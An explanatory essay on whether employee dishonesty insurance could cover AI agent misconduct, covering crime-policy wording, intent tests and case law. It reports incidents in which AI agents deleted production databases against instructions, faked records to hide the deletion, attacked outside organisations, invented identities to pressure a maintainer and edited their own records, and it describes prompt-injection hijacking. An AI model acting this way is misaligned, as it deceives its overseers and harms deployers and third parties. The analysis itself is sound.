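# Employee dishonesty insurance as a model for insuring AI agent misconduct

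## How employee dishonesty insurance works and why it is compared with AI agents

Employee dishonesty insurance, also called fidelity insurance or a fidelity bond, pays an employer for losses that its employees cause by theft or fraud. Businesses other than financial firms usually buy it as part of a crime policy, the standard commercial policy that also covers forgery, computer fraud and similar losses. Companies now give AI systems some of the logins and payment authority that bookkeepers hold. A few insurers, brokers and researchers have started to ask whether insurance designed for employee dishonesty could cover those systems too.

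### One claim, from theft to payment

FPPF Chemical, a family-owned company in Buffalo, New York, employed the same controller for almost 25 years. From January 2002, she padded her pay and bought things for herself on the company's American Express card. She had taken $491,893 by the time FPPF fired her in November 2015, according to prosecutors' figures reported by the local public broadcaster, BTPM (2016). The insurance broker Lawley says the owner looked into the accounts only after an argument over the company's bereavement policy. The controller pleaded guilty to grand larceny and had repaid $80,000 by her sentencing, Insurance Journal (2016) reported.

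A year before the discovery, a Lawley adviser had suggested that FPPF raise its limit, the most an insurer will pay under a policy, from $250,000 to $500,000. The increase added roughly $500 to the premium. FPPF reported its claim at once and the insurer repaid the full $491,893. Under the old limit, the company would have been $241,893 short. Lawley tells this story to sell policies, and few claims can fall just under a limit that the customer doubled a year earlier, but the claim followed the usual steps. Between the report and the payment, the employer files a notarized proof of loss. According to Lewis, Fogarty and O'Malley, this document explains how the scheme worked, who carried it out, when the employer discovered it, the period it covers and the total loss, with documents to support each part. The insurer's claims staff then assess it.

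An employee dishonesty policy can have a deductible, the part of each loss that the insured pays before the insurer pays anything. The head of a motor vehicle division in Douglas County, Nebraska, took $121,593, partly by asking clerks for cash refunds on vehicle registrations. The insurer, Travelers, paid $101,593 and the county paid the $20,000 deductible, according to Claims Journal's *Insurance Covers Most of the Money Embezzled From Neb. County* (2006). A low coverage limit can leave the insured with a much larger share of the loss. In the town of Clay City, Indiana, state examiners found about $346,000 in unauthorized or undocumented payments and purchases by the clerk-treasurer over four years. The town had $2,500 of employee theft coverage and an official bond of $45,000 for each year, according to the Indiana State Board of Accounts' *Special Investigation Report of Clerk-Treasurer,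 Town of Clay City*.

An exclusion removes a named kind of loss from the coverage; crime policies typically exclude theft by the owner. An endorsement is a document attached to a policy that changes its standard terms, often by adding coverage for an extra premium. Underwriting is how the insurer decides whom to insure, on what terms and at what price. An underwriter may ask an applicant who checks each employee's work. In Clay City the same official prepared the claims for payment, signed the checks and reconciled the bank accounts, which would have counted heavily against an application.

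### From named clerks to the crime policy

Before companies sold this protection, a clerk who handled money often had to find a relative or patron who would promise to repay anything the clerk stole. In the nineteenth century, guarantee companies began to sell that promise for one named clerk at a time, so employers had to guess in advance who might steal. A blanket bond removes the guesswork by covering all of an organization's employees up to a stated limit (Insurer Brain, *Fidelity bond*). *Solving the Jigsaw Puzzle of Employee Dishonesty Claims* (Dandelles, 2023) points out that drafters also often revised policy wording after courts had read it in ways the drafters never intended.

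The law firm K&L Gates divides the field into two main products: the financial institution bond, for banks, stockbrokers, insurers and finance companies, and the commercial crime policy, for everyone else, including governments. In the United States, the data company Verisk publishes a standard crime program under the ISO name, with policy forms, endorsements, rules and advisory loss costs (estimates of expected claims that insurers can use to set premiums). Coverage for fraudulent impersonation, in which a criminal poses as, say, the company president and orders a wire transfer, used to be an endorsement. In its 2022 revision, Verisk moved this coverage into the main forms where it fitted and widened it to deal with faked changes to a supplier's bank details. If the crime policy ever covers AI agents, that coverage will probably start as an endorsement too.

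Calling fidelity coverage a "bond" is misleading because it works differently from a surety bond. Under a surety bond, the person whose performance the bond guarantees still owes the money, and a surety that pays expects to get it back from that person. With fidelity coverage, the employer buys the policy and the insurer pays the employer. The insurer expects that it will never recover some losses, and it spreads their cost over the premiums of many employers. The thief may well owe restitution too, but that is a poor source of funds. The Douglas County official had paid none of his when the county collected from Travelers.

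Fidelity coverage is also first-party insurance, which pays for losses the insured business itself suffers, whereas liability insurance covers harm to others for which the business is legally responsible. A New York court applied this distinction strictly in 2025. Cadaret, a financial firm, had settled claims over a fraudulent scheme run by one of its employees, and it asked its insurer, Great American, to cover the settlement under a financial institution bond. The bond covered loss "resulting directly" from an employee's dishonest acts, and the court ruled that it did not cover the settlement because third parties' losses were not a direct loss to Cadaret, according to Simpson Thacher's *New York Court Rules That Financial Institution Bond Does Not Cover Losses* (2025).

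### AI agents, and three ways they cause losses

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as moving money or changing files, with little or no human approval of each step. The deployer is the business that uses the agent, and it would buy the insurance, as an employer does with employee dishonesty insurance. The model provider is the company that trains and supplies the AI model on which the agent runs. Human employees have no equivalent of a model provider, and this difference causes much of the difficulty with the comparison.

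*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) sets out the fullest plan for insuring agents. It argues that insurers could offer explicit AI agent coverage with limits in the billions by 2030, provided the industry builds shared infrastructure such as incident data, standards and catastrophe models. Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that raised $15 million in seed money in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The company sells insurance and certification for AI agents, so Trout has a business interest in the market the report is optimistic about.

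Agent misconduct means a harmful act by an AI agent that breaks its instructions or exceeds its authority, whether or not the agent can be said to have intended it. In one example from Trout and colleagues, a user told a coding agent from the software company Replit to freeze all changes. The agent instead deleted a live production database and then faked about 4,000 records to cover the deletion. Embezzlers often falsify records too, as in Clay City, where the examiners found altered bank statements.

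An AI system can also cause a loss through honest error rather than dishonesty, as when Air Canada's customer service chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that did not exist and the airline had to honor it. The chatbot was doing the job the airline had given it but got a fact wrong. This difference can decide a claim under a crime policy. *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, an April 2026 guide for corporate insurance buyers from the insurer Chubb, considers an AI tool in a finance department that generates payments to the wrong beneficiary. Chubb expects the dispute would be about whether that was fraud or error, because many crime policies do not cover pure error.

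In a hijacking, an outsider takes over the agent's behavior, usually through prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and the agent follows them instead of its own. Similarly, a bookkeeper might wire money on the orders of someone posing as the company's president. The bookkeeper was careless or unlucky but stole nothing, and the standard crime program handles the loss under its fraudulent impersonation coverage, separately from employee theft.

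Real incidents are not always this easy to classify. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS Software's production databases and their backups in nine seconds. The most recent surviving copy was three months old. No attacker was involved. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, the agent broke safety rules and used an access token with excessive permissions. Breaking the rules makes this misconduct, even though the agent gained nothing. But the token's excessive permissions were also a lapse in the deployer's security, and a claims adjuster would ask about them.

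Some designs avoid having to sort accidental violations from deliberate ones. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the firm supplying an agent set aside a deposit. Users receive a fixed sum from it whenever the recorded actions show that the agent broke a stated rule. The scheme covers violations "whether accidental or deliberate", and it pays even when a user provoked the violation by prompt injection. This makes claims simple to decide, but it gives up the narrow definition of the insured act that fidelity insurers rely on. The scheme is also closer to a product guarantee than to insurance that an employer buys.

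### The comparison and the conditions behind it

An AI agent, like a clerk, holds credentials and discretion and can misuse both. Chubb's guide makes a similar comparison, saying that as AI systems draft communications and approve actions, they increasingly function like "a delegated employee or agent". Chubb is mostly concerned about liability, because others may hold the company responsible for what the system does. *AI-driven fraud and corporate crime* (Wells, 2026), from the broker WTW, observes that crime policies commonly define an employee as a "natural person", so coverage may come into question once AI fills roles that people used to hold. At least one company, a commercial real estate firm, wanted its AI agent covered as a regular employee but had to take a special policy instead, Phil Dawson of the specialist AI insurer Armilla told AFP (*Who covers AI business blunders?*, The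 Star, 2026).

The comparison covers only some of the harm that agents do. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their agents had escaped controlled test environments and carried out cyberattacks on companies without direct human instruction. Carrier Management (2026) reported that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies. The attacks caused no reported damage, but any damage would have fallen on the companies attacked, and after the Cadaret ruling a fidelity form seems unlikely to cover that. The PocketOS incident, in which an agent destroyed its deployer's data, is much closer to an employee harming their employer.

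Ozzie Gooen, who writes on the risks of delegating work to people and to AI, made an early attempt to quantify the comparison. In *Fidelity Insurance*, a web page in the Delegation Risk Framework, Gooen reasons that if an employer can insure against theft by the person who handles its money, the premium is a market estimate of the expected loss from that person's dishonesty. A premium P covers p × L plus expenses and profit, where p is the yearly chance of a claim and L is the average payment, so p × L should be somewhat less than P. The idea is useful, but Gooen wrote the site in a few days with substantial help from Anthropic's model Claude, and cautions in its *About This Site* page that the site's figures are illustrative and that some may be wrong.

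FPPF's policy shows both the use and the limits of such a reading. If the $500 bought one year's coverage for the layer between $250,000 and $500,000, an insurer that hoped to break even must have expected a total loss of that layer less than once in 500 policy-years. Yet when FPPF bought the extra coverage, its controller had been stealing for almost thirteen years. The premium reflected the average risk among companies that looked like FPPF to an underwriter, and almost nothing about its controller. For AI agents, even the average risk is hard to estimate.

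Gooen also gives reasons why employee theft is insurable, and three of them can serve as conditions for judging whether AI agent misconduct is insurable too. They overlap with the more general criteria in the glossary of Trout and colleagues, which include a calculable chance of loss and many independent, similar risks. Under that glossary, losses must also be accidental. Employee theft meets this criterion because the employer, who holds the policy, did not intend the loss, regardless of what the employee intended.

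An insurer needs a loss history to estimate how often employees steal and how much. Decades of claims provide that history, and the estimate stays useful because next year's bookkeepers will behave much like last year's. Trout and colleagues doubt that an estimate for AI agents would stay useful in the same way, because the length of tasks agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months.

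Insurers must be able to manage moral hazard, the tendency of insured parties to take less care because someone else bears the loss. In Gooen's *The Insurer's Dilemma*, an invented dialogue in the Delegation Risk Framework, a fully insured employer admits that she would pick a brilliant but unpredictable analyst over a safe, mediocre one. A deployer could make the same choice between an agent that waits for approval and a faster one that does not. To limit this, fidelity insurers use deductibles and require employers to have controls in place. The same tools help against adverse selection, the tendency of riskier buyers to seek insurance most eagerly when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones.

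Losses must also be largely independent. When a controller in Buffalo pads her pay, a treasurer's office in Nebraska is no more likely to lose money that week, so premiums from many honest workplaces can pay for the few thefts. Correlated failure, meaning losses at many insured businesses from one shared cause such as a defect in a common AI model, would undermine this pooling of risk. Trout and colleagues cite a figure that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments. They also point out that employees, though they readily fall for phishing emails, do not all receive the same update on the same day.

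## What counts as employee theft, and whether an AI agent can commit it

An insurer pays an employee theft claim only if the loss fits the policy's wording. The standard US wording is form CR 00 22, Insurance Services Office's *Commercial Crime Policy* (2021), in its June 2022 edition. Its employee theft clause covers loss of or damage to money, securities and other property "resulting directly from" theft by an employee. The form defines theft, employee and each kind of property, and nearly all of these definitions are hard to apply to an AI agent.

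### Who is an employee

Under the form, an employee must be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company. That person must work in the insured's service and under its direction and control, and the insured must pay them directly in salary, wages or commissions. The definition also covers temporary staff, leased workers, interns and former employees who return as consultants, but they too must be natural persons. It excludes agents, brokers and independent contractors. The drafters had sales agents and similar intermediaries in mind, but the word "agent" would still make it awkward for a deployer to argue that its AI agent was an employee.

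An AI agent meets one part of the definition, because the deployer directs and controls it, probably more closely than most employers control a clerk. Dandelles notes that courts deciding who is an employee often look past the contract to what the individual actually does for the business. An agent that pays invoices all day does a clerk's work. It earns no wages, but that is a minor obstacle, since standard endorsements already add unpaid volunteers and officers. The natural-person requirement is a much bigger obstacle, because software is not a human being, whatever work it does.

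WTW's February 2026 warning was about this requirement. Wells reports that crime insurers continue to suggest that using AI will not stop a business from recovering on an otherwise covered claim. That should hold when a bookkeeper uses an AI agent to siphon off payments, because a human employee is behind the theft. But employee theft coverage requires the theft to be "at the behest of an employee", and an agent that goes wrong by itself has no employee behind it.

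The commercial real estate firm that had to take out a special policy for its AI agent may have met this problem. Phil Dawson, who described the case in The Star, did not say which policy term was the obstacle. The natural-person requirement is the obvious candidate, but an underwriter who could not price the risk might have refused under any wording.

The form covers theft by an employee "whether identified or not", so an employer does not have to name the thief. Until recently, an unexplained transfer from an internal account, with no sign of a break-in, was strong evidence of theft by an employee. Where clerks and AI agents use the same payment system, the employer may first have to show that a person made the transfer.

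### Adding an AI agent by endorsement

Insurers can already cover theft by outsiders who act for a business through a standard endorsement, CR 25 02, which adds designated agents to the definition of employee. The insured lists each agent in a schedule and chooses a limit for it, which is part of the policy's overall limit. According to the trade publication PropertyCasualty360, an agent and all its partners, members, officers and staff count as one employee. A similar rider for savings banks, described by PropertyCasualty360 (2008), allows the insured to list a person, a partnership or a corporation. Fidelity insurers have therefore covered dishonesty by agents that are not natural persons, although those agents always had people working in them who could steal.

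An AI version could keep most of this structure. Its schedule would need to identify the agent by more than a product name, probably by the model version, the credentials the agent holds and the systems it can reach. Even then, the provider might update the model during the policy year, and the insurer would be covering an agent it had never assessed.

The rule that an agent and its staff count as one employee would greatly affect coverage for AI agents, because one AI agent can run as hundreds of copies. The form treats all thefts by one employee as a single occurrence, even if they are unrelated, and applies the limit once to each occurrence. Suppose a deployer lists its payment agent with a limit of $100,000, and two copies cause unrelated losses of $80,000 each. Ignoring the deductible, the insurer pays $100,000 if the copies count as one employee and $160,000 if they count as two. An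 insurer would want the one-employee rule, and a deployer with many copies would then need a limit far above the loss expected from any single copy.

CR 25 02 treats outside agents listed on its schedule as employees who can commit theft, but it doesn't change the definition of theft. It also withholds "faithful performance" coverage for those agents, even where the policy provides it for other employees. That coverage pays when people fail to carry out their duties, even if they were not dishonest. If an AI agent were listed on the schedule, the policy could therefore pay only for losses from its theft, not from its poor work.

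### Theft, property and direct loss

The form defines theft as "the unlawful taking of property to the deprivation of the Insured". This includes forgery, meaning signing another's name with intent to deceive. Courts disagree about what makes a taking "unlawful". Dandelles describes some courts that apply the state's criminal law and others that ask whether an average policyholder would regard the conduct as an unlawful taking, as well as a recent trend toward reading "unlawful taking" broadly.

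Two court decisions from 2023 interpreted employee theft broadly. *Compliance, crimes, and coverage* (Fehling, Ahmad and Revis, 2023) describes both from the standpoint of lawyers who represent policyholders. In Texas, an employee of a tax firm falsified clients' tax information to earn bigger commissions. He pleaded guilty to mail fraud and money laundering, neither of which is theft, but the appeals court still found an unlawful taking. In the other case, an employee of the food company Cargill lied internally about the price that grain would fetch in Albany, New York, and entered false sales contracts, which led Cargill to ship too much grain there. Her insurer objected that she had never taken the grain. The federal appeals court ruled that she didn't need to physically seize it, because her control over pricing and records was enough.

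The reasoning in Cargill helps a deployer because an AI agent acts almost entirely through records. But both employees were people who lied for money, so neither court had to decide whether the wrongdoer was capable of theft. A court that used criminal law to decide what is "unlawful" would normally look for an intent to deprive the owner of property.

The lost property must also be of a kind the policy covers. Money includes bank deposits, so an agent that wires funds away could cause a loss of covered property. "Other property" must be tangible, and its definition excludes electronic data and computer programs. Deleting a database therefore causes no covered loss, whether a coding agent does it or a human programmer does it out of spite. An insurer could close this gap for both by adding data to the covered property and charging for the extra coverage.

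The form's separate computer fraud coverage does not help much either. It pays when a fraudulent entry or change in a computer system sends money or property beyond the insured's control. It excludes entries by an employee "or other person or entity with authorized access", and a deployer's agent normally has authorized access because the deployer gave it a login. The deployer could reply that software is neither a person nor an entity, but the deployer would still have to show that the entry was fraudulent.

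How a court reads "resulting directly from" determines how much of the loss is covered. Cargill's employee embezzled about $3 million, and her scheme also cost the company $29 million in unnecessary freight. The insurer agreed to pay only the $3 million. The court awarded both sums because Cargill would not have paid the freight without the scheme and no other cause had intervened. Other courts hold that "direct means direct" and, as Dandelles explains, ask whether the dishonest acts actually depleted the insured's funds.

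Even on Cargill's generous reading, the form excludes indirect losses, such as income the business did not earn and most damages it owes to others. When an agent disables a company's systems, lost sales and customers' claims may well be the largest losses. An optional clause covers theft of a client's property, but only if the insured can identify the employee who took it.

### Why insurers made intent part of the test

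The theft wording is fairly new. Early fidelity bonds covered loss through any dishonest act by an employee. According to Dandelles, courts interpreted "dishonest" so broadly that the bonds were turning into credit insurance, where a bank could try to recover on a loan that had simply gone bad. An American Bar Association handbook on loan losses links these decisions to soaring loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums). The insurers' trade association responded with a rider and with revised bonds in 1980 and 1986.

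Under the 1986 wording in Tokio Marine HCC's *Financial Institution Bond*, the employee must act with the "manifest intent" both to cause the insured the loss and to obtain a financial benefit. According to an advice column in PropertyCasualty360 (2008), insurers used the phrase because they did not want to pay for simple bookkeeping errors. The columnist was answering a subscriber whose insurer had refused a claim because the employee said he had meant his employer no direct harm. The columnist thought the insurer had misused the wording.

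In an interview with Insurance Journal (2005), Domenick Yezzi of ISO gave an example of what insurers wanted to exclude from coverage. A bank employee feels sorry for someone and approves an unjustified loan. The employee has made a bad loan but hasn't acted dishonestly, because he or she wanted neither to hurt the bank nor to profit.

Courts never settled on how to prove manifest intent, and Dandelles sets out three tests. Under the objective test, courts consider the natural consequences of the employee's acts, so Yezzi's lender might well be found to have manifest intent, since unjustified loans naturally lose money. The substantial-certainty test requires that the lender knew the loss was practically bound to follow. The specific-intent test requires a purpose to injure the employer and to gain from it, which the lender plainly lacked. An employee who empties the cash register has manifest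 intent under all three tests.

ISO changed its bank policy from "manifest intent" to "specific intent" in 2005, but its 2019 bank bond uses "manifest intent" again (PropertyCasualty360, 2020). Many commercial crime policies switched to "theft" because some in the industry thought it would be easier to understand. Intent still matters under those policies whenever a court consults criminal law to decide whether a taking was unlawful.

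Coverage also depends on whom the employee meant to hurt. A decision quoted in the Commercial Division Blog (2015) describes manifest intent as a continuum. Embezzlement is at one end, since an embezzler necessarily intends the employer's loss. Cheating an outsider for the employer's benefit is at the other end, and fidelity coverage does not apply to it. An AI agent that deceives people to finish its assigned task is close to the uncovered end.

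### What an agent's trace can prove about intent

The best-documented example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the ten runs were by Mythos 5, which attempted the challenge 43 times, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

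In the most serious run, the agent tried to place malicious code in an open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it, and when someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the rate of nine runs in 43 does not show how often a deployed agent would behave this way.

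If a person had done these things, any investigator would call it fraud. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's findings as severe overreach and dishonesty. But AISI explains that the agent was trying to complete its task and that nobody had told it to deceive anyone. It showed no purpose of causing AISI a loss, and it had no use for money. On the specific-intent approach, a claim would fail even if AISI had suffered a loss and Mythos 5 had been a human employee.

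What the agent knew is harder to establish. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other providers.

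A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's messages and tool calls during a task, and it often includes written reasoning. The AISI findings suggest that this reasoning is poor evidence of intent, although it looks like the direct evidence that fidelity insurers have always lacked. Under the substantial-certainty test, the outcome would depend on whether a court believed the reasoning in the trace or the answer to the direct question. An embezzler's denials are unreliable too, but an investigator can compare them with the embezzler's debts and spending, which an AI agent doesn't have.

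### Ayres and Balkin's case for ignoring intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin argue that courts should not look for intent in AI programs at all. Much of the law makes liability depend on intent, but they argue that today's AI programs do not have intentions as humans do. If courts kept looking for intent, people who used AI might escape liability for harm that they would have had to answer for if a human had caused it. Ayres and Balkin want the law to treat AI programs as agents that act for people and create risks, and to hold the people behind them responsible.

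Ayres and Balkin borrow two methods from existing law. Courts sometimes ascribe an intention to people, for example by presuming that someone who injures another meant the consequences. Courts also hold people to an objective standard, usually reasonable care, whatever they actually had in mind. Ayres and Balkin would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would require reasonable care from those who design, maintain and use it. Where the law holds a human to a higher standard, as it does someone managing a client's money, they would apply the same standard when an AI program does that work.

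Their justification depends on why the law considers a person's state of mind. In an online threats case, a prosecutor must show that the defendant understood the fear the words would cause, because otherwise people would censor lawful speech to stay safe. The requirement protects human liberty but lets some harmful conduct go unpunished. An AI program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear of prosecution, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason for society to accept that result when an AI program causes the harm.

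In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that an entity without a mind can have legal intent. They view intent as something the law has always used to assign responsibility. Courts infer it from conduct, and they convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would ask whether the law should treat an AI system's act as intentional for a specific legal purpose. They differ little in practice from Ayres and Balkin, who would also ascribe intentions to AI programs, and both papers leave humans responsible.

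Neither approach fits employee dishonesty insurance well. Ayres and Balkin mainly ask who compensates the victims of AI, but here the victim is the deployer, who is also the policyholder. A standard of reasonable care would make the policyholder's own supervision an issue in every claim, yet employee theft coverage is valuable largely because it pays employers who supervised badly, as it did for FPPF.

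Presuming that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions would turn a careless payment to the wrong supplier into an intended loss, because such a payment foreseeably costs the deployer money. Insurers rewrote their bonds to avoid paying for errors like that. The presumption closely resembles the objective approach to manifest intent, the loosest of the three tests.

Courts need a general theory of machine intent because they must apply statutes and precedents that mention intent. Insurers have a simpler option, because the parties to an insurance contract can choose a trigger (the event that makes the insurer pay) that doesn't depend on intent.

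### A trigger based on written authority

One possible trigger for coverage is an act by a listed AI agent that exceeded its written authority at the time, as shown by its logs. The insurer would pay for loss of covered property resulting directly from that act. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues' deposit scheme uses a similar trigger.

A policy trigger based on whether the agent exceeded its written authority would make claims easier to prove. An adjuster would compare that authority with the log of the agent's actions, without having to decide what the agent believed or wanted. If an agent may pay approved suppliers up to $10,000 each, a payment of $12,000 is outside its authority whatever its reasoning. The trigger would also give deployers a reason to write down what their agents may do. The evidence depends on the logs, though, and an agent that can alter them could destroy the proof of its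 own misconduct.

This trigger also covers some ordinary errors. Suppose the agent misreads an invoice for $1,200 and pays $12,000. The payment exceeds its authority, so the insurer covers it, even though the manifest intent requirement was meant to exclude such mistakes. If the agent makes the same mistake with a $900 invoice and pays $9,000, the payment is within its authority and the deployer bears the loss. The trigger can also miss conduct that looks dishonest. An agent that splits a forbidden $30,000 payment into four payments of $7,500 has followed the letter of its instructions, unless the deployer prohibited splitting.

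An authority trigger would give a deployer better protection against its AI agent than against its human employees, because a breach of company policy would be enough for coverage. Dandelles stresses that for an employee's purchases, the insured must prove that they were dishonest or unlawful, not just that they broke company policy.

The deployer also writes the document that defines the agent's authority, which is a serious weakness. An instruction such as "never pay the wrong supplier" would make every mistaken payment unauthorized, so the policy would become insurance against errors. An insurer would have to approve the document before the policy began and again after each change. The insurer would probably accept only rules that someone can check without judging the quality of the agent's work, such as payment limits, approved recipients and systems the agent may not use.

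The AISI test also shows why the form of the written authority matters. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering or not to use their open internet access, because earlier experience had not made such instructions seem necessary. If the written authority had consisted only of prohibitions, inventing people to pressure a maintainer would have broken none of them. A list of permitted actions would have ruled this out, but such a list is hard to write for an agent that is useful because it works out for itself how to do a task.

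A narrower trigger could require both an unauthorized act and an observable sign of deception, such as a falsified record, a false identity or a disabled control. This would exclude the misread invoice without requiring a finding about the agent's state of mind. It would also exclude some of the most destructive failures, because an agent can do enormous damage openly.

### Five incidents under both triggers

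The table applies the standard theft wording and the authority trigger to five incidents. The claims that fail under the theft wording would also fail under the manifest intent wording in bank bonds.

| Incident | Who suffered the loss | Anything like dishonesty | Theft by an employee | Act outside written authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent, 2025 | The business using the agent | Yes, fabricated records | No | Yes, it broke a freeze on changes |
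| PocketOS, April 2026 | PocketOS | None reported | No | Probably, it broke safety rules |
| Air Canada's chatbot | A customer, then the airline | No | No | Probably not |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026 | Hugging Face | Possibly | No | Probably, but the loss was not OpenAI's |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5, July 2026 | Nobody, though agents targeted outsiders | Yes, false identities and an edited record | No | Depends on how AISI wrote the authority |

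Replit's agent is the strongest example for comparing AI agents to dishonest employees, because it faked records. But it faked them only after deleting the database. A court applying the specific-intent approach would want evidence that the agent meant to cause the loss, and the faked records don't prove that, because people also cover up accidents. The authority trigger avoids this problem because the agent violated the freeze, which was an explicit instruction.

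PocketOS suffered the same kind of first-party loss, but no deception was reported. An insurer using the authority trigger would probably have to accept that the agent broke its rules, but would then argue about the access token, since a token with excessive permissions can look like authority the deployer granted. A careful policy would define the agent's authority by the written document, whatever its credentials technically allow. The narrower trigger, which also requires deception, would cover the Replit incident but not the PocketOS one.

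In both cases, the agents destroyed data, so a policy with the authority trigger would pay nothing unless the insurer also changed the definition of property to include data. A policy that copied the fidelity form and only replaced "employee" with "AI agent" would have paid for none of the five incidents. None of them involved an agent taking its deployer's money, the loss that employee theft coverage suits best. However, five well-known incidents are not a representative sample, and a business that loses money to its own payment agent has little reason to publicize it.

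Neither trigger covers a case like Air Canada's chatbot, which made a mistake while doing authorized work and left the airline liable to a customer. Such a claim fits more naturally under insurance for professional errors than under a crime policy.

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published an account of how its models had gone wrong, and a postmortem cited a lack of visibility into AI agents, according to the coverage listed in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. Any damage to Hugging Face would be a third-party loss for OpenAI, so OpenAI's employee theft coverage would not apply. It would be a first-party loss for Hugging Face, but Hugging Face's employee theft coverage would not apply either, because the agents were not its own. Hugging Face would have to claim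 under its cyber policy or seek compensation from OpenAI.

It is also unclear what counts as "authority" when the deployer has its facts wrong. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told that the targets were simulated and that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Although nobody had authorized access to those systems, an insurer could reasonably call this the deployer's mistake, so the policy would need to specify in advance how to treat such cases.

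These incidents also show that complete logs do not guarantee that anyone will notice a loss. Anthropic found three of the four by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, in transcripts that the first scan had missed. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity. Few deployers could search their agents' records on that scale, and a deployer cannot claim for an unauthorized act it never finds.

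## Exclusions, termination clauses and limits

An insurer can refuse to pay for a loss even if it meets the definition of employee theft. The standard crime form excludes certain losses, ends coverage for an employee whom the insured knows to be dishonest, and caps the payment for each theft or series of thefts. Insurers wrote these clauses with human thieves in mind, long before they drafted exclusions aimed at AI.

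### Losses the form excludes

The Insurance Services Office's form excludes theft by the insured itself and by its partners or members (the owners of a limited liability company). Without this exclusion, a sole owner could take the company's money and then claim the loss. The rule is harder on partnerships, because if one partner steals from the others, the innocent partners have no claim. Insurers sell endorsements that count partners or members as employees, and PropertyCasualty360's *Crime and Employee Dishonesty* lists both endorsements among the 2022 forms.

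A second exclusion applies when the only proof of a loss, or of its size, is an inventory count or a profit and loss computation. Stock may be missing because an employee stole it, but also because of shoplifting, spoilage or a miscounted delivery. If the employer can prove a loss another way, such as with a confession, it may then use its stock records to support the amount.

The exclusion for indirect loss also applies to the cost of proving the claim. According to Allmerica Financial Benefits Insurance Company's *Government Crime Policy Declarations*, the town of Canton, Connecticut, had a 2021–2024 policy that covered some of this cost, paying up to $5,000 for outside accountants to calculate the amount of a covered loss. The town still had to pay to establish that a loss had occurred.

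Employee theft coverage also excludes trading losses, whether the employee traded in the insured's name or through a fictitious account. The form gives no reason, but the likely one is that the employer keeps the profit when an unauthorized trade succeeds, so if the insurer covered the losses, the employer could gain from letting its staff make risky trades. Trading losses can also be far larger than the amount an employee could steal.

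The last of these exclusions applies to loss caused by an employee who committed a dishonest act before the policy began, if the insured also learned of the act before then. A separate termination clause applies when the insured learns of a dishonest act later.

### How coverage ends for one employee

The termination clause ends coverage for an employee as soon as someone at the insured company whose knowledge counts under the policy learns of theft or "any other fraudulent or dishonest act" by that employee, even if the act happened before the company hired them. The insurer doesn't have to give notice, and coverage for other employees continues. The newly discovered theft stays covered, since otherwise no claim could succeed, but the employer bears any later loss that the same employee causes. Insurers reason that an employer that knowingly keeps a dishonest employee should carry the risk,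 according to Anderson Kill (2023), a law firm that represents policyholders. The insurer can also end coverage for any employee, dishonest or not, by mailing at least 30 days' notice.

Courts have read "dishonest" broadly in termination clauses. In *Capital Bank & Trust Co. v Gulf Ins. Co* (2012), the bank's president had discovered in 2001 that a senior loan officer had forged the president's signature on loan renewals and extensions. The president told the officer not to do it again and informed the chairman, but the bank took no further action because the officer was its top-performing loan officer. A new fidelity bond began in December 2002. In October 2003, the bank discovered several years of forgeries that had led to more than $1.7 million in losses. The bank argued that the forgeries found in 2001 had cost it nothing, but the New York Appellate Division held that a dishonest act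 need not cause a loss or be a crime. Coverage for the loan officer had therefore ended as soon as the bond began.

An employer can lose coverage this way even if it thinks the employee has only shown poor judgment. In March 1973, an auditor found that J. L. Barksdale, a vice president at the mortgage broker C. Douglas Wilson, was advancing money to builders before the federal housing department had approved it and putting false dates on the government's forms. Barksdale admitted this and said that all lenders did it. The company stopped the practice but kept him, and within days two new insurers took over its fidelity coverage. In April, the company learned that Barksdale had also falsely certified that he held letters of credit securing some loans. It eventually lost more than $1.25 million.

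In *C. Douglas Wilson & Company v. Insurance Company of North America* (1979), a jury found for the company, but the trial judge overrode the verdict and the Fourth Circuit agreed. The majority adopted a definition of dishonesty that includes "a disposition to lie or cheat" and requires no intent to profit or to harm the employer. The new insurers owed nothing because the company had known about the false dates. The old insurer owed nothing because its policy covered only losses discovered before it expired. One judge dissented, arguing that a jury should decide whether a reasonable employer would have recognized the false dates as dishonest.

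### Whose knowledge counts

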